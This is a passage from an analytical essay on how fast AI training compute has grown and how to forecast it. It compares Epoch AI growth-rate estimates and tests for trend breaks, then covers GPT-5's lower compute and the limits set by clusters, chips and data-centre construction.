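| Large models only | 3.0 months, from September 2015 | 8.7 months |

The doubling time in the first row is close to the 3.4 months in *AI and compute*, so the 2018 estimate described its period well, but it failed as a forecast. If all models are treated as following a single trend, growth slowed after that period. If the large models are excluded, the growth rate hardly changed, and the 2015 break was a level shift at a few rich companies.

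A level shift can look like two slope changes. Suppose training compute doubles every six months, and over two years the leading companies also raise their spending on each model 100-fold. The compute used in their largest runs then doubles about every 2.3 months during those two years and every six months afterwards. An analyst who fits lines to the largest runs finds a speed-up followed by a slowdown, although the underlying pace never changed.

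The gap between the two groups is weak evidence that they are really separate. Cutting a single bell-shaped distribution of models at 0.76 standard deviations always leaves two groups with averages about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The slope and fit that Sevilla and colleagues report for 2016 to 2022 imply a scatter of roughly 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) around one line. The cut alone would therefore produce a gap of about two orders of magnitude, close to the two to three that they found. Their better argument is that company budgets jumped at the time, though they say they are not confident in the distinction.

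### A slowdown that depends on which models count

Epoch AI returned to the question with 333 compute estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024. It dropped the old definition of large models and counted those that were among the ten largest when they appeared. It summarised recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, but the estimates for particular groups varied more widely:

| Models counted | Period, up to May 2024 | Growth per year |
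|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1 times |
| Ten largest at release | From 2010 | 5.3 times |
| Ten largest at release, without two AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 4.2 times |
| At least 0.76 standard deviations above others of their time | From 2010 | 3.7 times |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5 times |
| Ten largest language models at release | From mid-2020 | 5.0 times |

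Over five years, the lowest and highest growth rates in the table give projections of training compute that differ by a factor of more than 100. The rate for language models is high because they started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. Their growth then slowed.

For the ten largest models, Epoch AI compared a single exponential with a two-segment line and with a version that also allows a jump. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two-segment line has a BIC 20.9 lower than the single exponential, compared with 3.5 for the break in the ECI. It also came out best in every resampled data set and put the slowdown in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The BIC difference of 20.9 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 35,000. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a few developers trained most of these models and the models'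 errors are probably related, but the evidence for some slowdown is still strong.

The form of the break is less clear, and the estimated growth rate after it depends heavily on the two AlphaGo systems, which generated most of their training data by playing games. Without them, the version with a jump fits about as well as the continuous one and gives growth after the break of 4.8 times a year instead of 4.2. With them, the version with a jump fits clearly better, and the continuous version gives growth of only 3.3 times a year.

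The test found no break among all notable models. This is only weak evidence against a break, because those models scatter about two and a half times as widely around their trend, which makes a moderate change in slope harder to detect.

Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments used less compute than existing machines could provide, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Training runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, and growth in compute slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

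### The cost of extending the wrong regime

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, or roughly 200,000 times in five years. Growth of 5 times a year gives about 3,000 times over the same span. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 66, even though both growth rates come from periods in the same record.

GPT-4 provides a test of how well different growth rates predict training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. The table projects compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date at each growth rate.

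| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Forecast divided by GPT-4's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 0.4 |
| 4 times | Later summary, lower end | 0.7 |
| 5 times | Later summary, upper end | 1.4 |
| 6.9 times | Ten largest at release, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.3 |
| 11.5 times | *AI and compute* | 14 |

A forecaster in 2020 could have used only the first, fourth and fifth rates. The rows that look most accurate use data from the period being forecast. The two rates fitted to the decade before GPT-3 still give forecasts that are off by only a factor of about three, one too high and one too low, while the rate from the fastest five years gives a forecast that is off by a factor of 14.

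A forecaster could have used prices to anticipate the break earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If it improved at that rate while training compute doubled every 3.4 months, the cost of a run would rise in five years from $35 million, the estimated cost of AlphaGo Zero, to about $1 trillion. If compute grew fivefold a year instead, the cost would rise to about $15 billion. Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in January 2022 and concluded that the 2018 trend was unsustainable.

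### The newest estimates

The November update of *Trends in AI* still gives fivefold annual growth since 2020, based on models among the five largest at release. A summary by Epoch AI from earlier in 2026 gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, that interval compounds to growth of between about 1,000-fold and almost 8,000-fold.

According to that summary, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record therefore grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose performance Epoch AI tested in November.

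A growth rate of 5 times a year therefore mainly describes the years up to 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis required at least ten models on either side of a break, so the same test could not find a change in 2026 until enough newer models had compute estimates. The estimated trend may also flatten without any change in actual training if developers disclose less about their largest runs than about smaller ones. Limited disclosure is also why METR's finding that compute growth did not drive Anthropic's acceleration relies on internal records.

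### What GPT-5's low compute means

Before GPT-5, each main GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, used to take about 100 times as much compute as the post-training that follows. In 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training by a factor of ten without losing performance. Developers could then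 spend $22 million to match a model that had used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare while competitors were catching up.

Whether GPT-5 appears as a low point depends on the series. A record of the largest runs leaves it out, while a series of OpenAI's flagship models shows a sharp drop. A series of the best-performing models shows a more gradual slowdown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of these models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. The largest runs grew about 5 times a year over the same period, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce the best models.

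Noise is a poor explanation for GPT-5, since OpenAI had a reason to train a smaller model and other developers made similar choices. There was a real break in the relation between training compute and performance. Whether there was also a lasting break in compute itself depends partly on what one counts. For OpenAI, the available measures moved very differently between 2024 and 2025:

| What one counts | Change |
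|---|---|
| Final training run, GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Probably fell |
| Spending on compute for research and training | About $5 billion to $9 billion |
| Power capacity of all its computers, year-end | 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts |
| Computing power of all its computers, year-end | Grew about 4.4-fold |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI and include computers that serve users. They are relevant to forecasts of total AI use, but they would overstate growth in training compute if a growing share of these computers went to running models. Counting only final training runs, however, omits experiments, which Epoch AI reports used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. It is also unclear how to count a large model that generates training data for a smaller one.

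Growth in post-training compute also adds little to a final run's total until post-training makes up a large share of it, as described earlier for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months and argued in September 2025 that developers probably could not sustain that pace for much more than a year. It therefore expected total training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can properly score the forecast without a public estimate of the model's training compute.

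### Clusters and construction plans

Training runs need computing clusters, which are easier for outsiders to observe than the runs themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. On a logarithmic scale, half of this growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. Power needs and hardware costs doubled about once a year.

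The choice of data affects these rates too. Company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public ones by a factor of 1.9. The data set covers only 10–20% of total capacity. Several systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, so starting the trend line earlier might have given slower growth.

Pilz and colleagues calculate that if these trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They expect power to be the main obstacle, though companies could spread a training run over several sites.

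Training compute has grown faster than clusters partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020 and argues that, rather than train for more than about nine months, developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and five-year growth from about 3,000-fold to 600-fold. No test on past compute data could predict this slowdown. Developers could avoid it by adding chips faster.

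Chip supply may also limit the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with 25% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. As Epoch AI also points out, their growth has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

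Data-centre construction gives more precise warning of a break. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and satellite images and permits reveal many of them long before they open. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites lets us compare that trend with what companies were building. The unit is a million H100 equivalents, the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips.

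| Date | Largest site according to the plans | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Late September 2027 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| October 2027 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Mid-November 2027 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| January 2028 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

The plans show a 15-month pause and then a rapid catch-up that still leaves the largest site about 30% below the trend in January 2028. A forecaster could not have predicted the pause from past records alone, and might have mistaken it for a lasting break once it began.

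The record capacity for a single site can also stay the same while total capacity grows. Under the same plans, three other sites would reach about one million H100 equivalents in October and November 2026. None would exceed Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, but a developer could train on several sites at once.

Plans also change. By November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, although its June list had shown no site above 1.1 million until October 2027. A list of known projects omits expansions that nobody has announced or photographed, and some listed projects will open late. Such a list is still better evidence than a fitted line for about the next two years. Most sites that would open later are not yet under construction, so forecasters have to rely on the trend and on limits such as power, money and chip supply for those dates.
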